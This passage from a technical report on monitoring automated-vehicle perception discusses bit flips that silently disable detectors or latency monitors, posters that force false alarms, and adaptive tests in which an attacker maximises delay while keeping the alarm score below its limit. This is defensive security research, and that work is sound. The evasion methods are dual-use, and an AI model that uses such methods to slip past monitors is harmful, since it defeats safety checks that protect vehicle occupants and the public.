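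| Effect of one fault | Decision trees | Linear models and neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate falls by at least 5 points | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| False-alarm rate rises by at least 5 points | 2.5% | 16.3% |
| Both rates change by less than 0.1 points | 70.2% | 30.9% |

The worst fault in one decision tree reduced its detection rate from 97% to 37%, and a single flipped bit in one linear model reduced its detection rate to zero. A majority vote among ten equally weighted detectors reduced the share of dangerous faults in 26 of 27 comparisons. The researchers predicted that protecting 16 of the decision tree's 115 parts would limit the worst loss to 3.3 percentage points. They did not test faults in physical chips.

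A latency monitor is simpler, but a fault can disable it just as completely. Suppose it stores a limit of 100 ms as 100,000 microseconds in a 32-bit number. Flipping one high bit raises the limit to about 18 minutes, so the monitor would practically never raise an alarm. If a different bit flips, the limit can drop to 34 ms, and the monitor would trigger constantly in the earlier design, where normal results are regularly older than that.

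Constant alarms would be obvious, but a monitor that cannot raise an alarm looks like a working one in a car that nobody attacks. The safety processor should therefore keep several copies of the limit and regularly simulate a late result to check that the alarm still works.

### Alarms that an attacker wants

An attacker may want to set off the alarm, especially if the car responds by stopping. This does not require an adversarial input. A large poster of a crowd could make a detector report dozens of people simply because it recognises them.

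The earlier estimate, that about one alarm in twelve would be real, assumed that nobody triggers alarms on purpose. Suppose 20,000 cars pass a poster each day and it overloads the detector in 1% of them. The poster would then cause 200 alarms a day, twice the number of ordinary false alarms in the earlier example of a 100,000-car fleet.

If the car stops at every alarm, a lower alarm limit makes stops easier to cause, and a higher one lets latency attacks add more delay without setting off an alarm. Responding only to late results, as recommended earlier, mostly avoids this conflict, because limits on boxes and tracks keep a poster from making results late. An attacker who does delay the results can still make the car slow down, but that is the right response to late results.

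Someone can also stop an automated car by standing in front of it, so forced alarms are a greater concern when one poster or one piece of malware affects many cars. A manufacturer could look for alarms that cluster at one location, although a busy junction would also produce a cluster. Frequent false alarms might also persuade operators to switch the monitor off, as Zeraatkar and colleagues warn about malware detectors. The attacker could then follow with a real attack.

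### What an adaptive test would have to include

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the monitor and designs the attack around it. For a latency attack, this means searching for the alteration δ that solves

maximise delay(x + δ), subject to alarm score(x + δ) < h,

where h is the alarm limit. The testers should set h beforehand, using clean driving on other days. They should also run the same search without the alarm condition, to check that a failed attack failed because of the monitor and not because the search was poor. For a misprediction attack, steering error replaces delay, and ready-made images will usually meet the alarm condition without any effort.

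The test should cover attackers with different kinds of access:

| What the attacker controls | Attacker's aim | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Delay without an alarm | Age of the oldest result the car uses |
| The scene | An alarm from a harmless object | Braking or stops, and time until the car recovers |
| A program without administrator rights | Wrong steering without an alarm | Steering error at each level of added load |
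| A program with administrator rights | Normal readings during an attack | Share of attacks that independent checks detect |
| A program that runs for hours | A higher baseline | Latency reached before an alarm |

Testers should test the monitor on the vehicle's own computer, both cool and hot, and report false alarms per hour at the same limit. Otherwise, a developer could make the monitor look secure by choosing a limit that causes constant false alarms in normal driving.

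None of the load-monitoring experiments on vehicles or GPUs described earlier included an adaptive test. Deng and colleagues did not design any of their five attacks to avoid the monitor, and the studies by Zoppi and Ceccarelli and by Bouhlal and Brust used standard attacks and image distortions. TrackShield's developers did not run an adaptive test either, and Ma and colleagues adapted their projector attack only to image filters.

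Paul and Zuzak came closest to testing evasion with their power monitor for microcontrollers, but their attacker only weakened the perturbation until the alarm stopped. All 500 runs of each attack failed, but even for this simple strategy the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.
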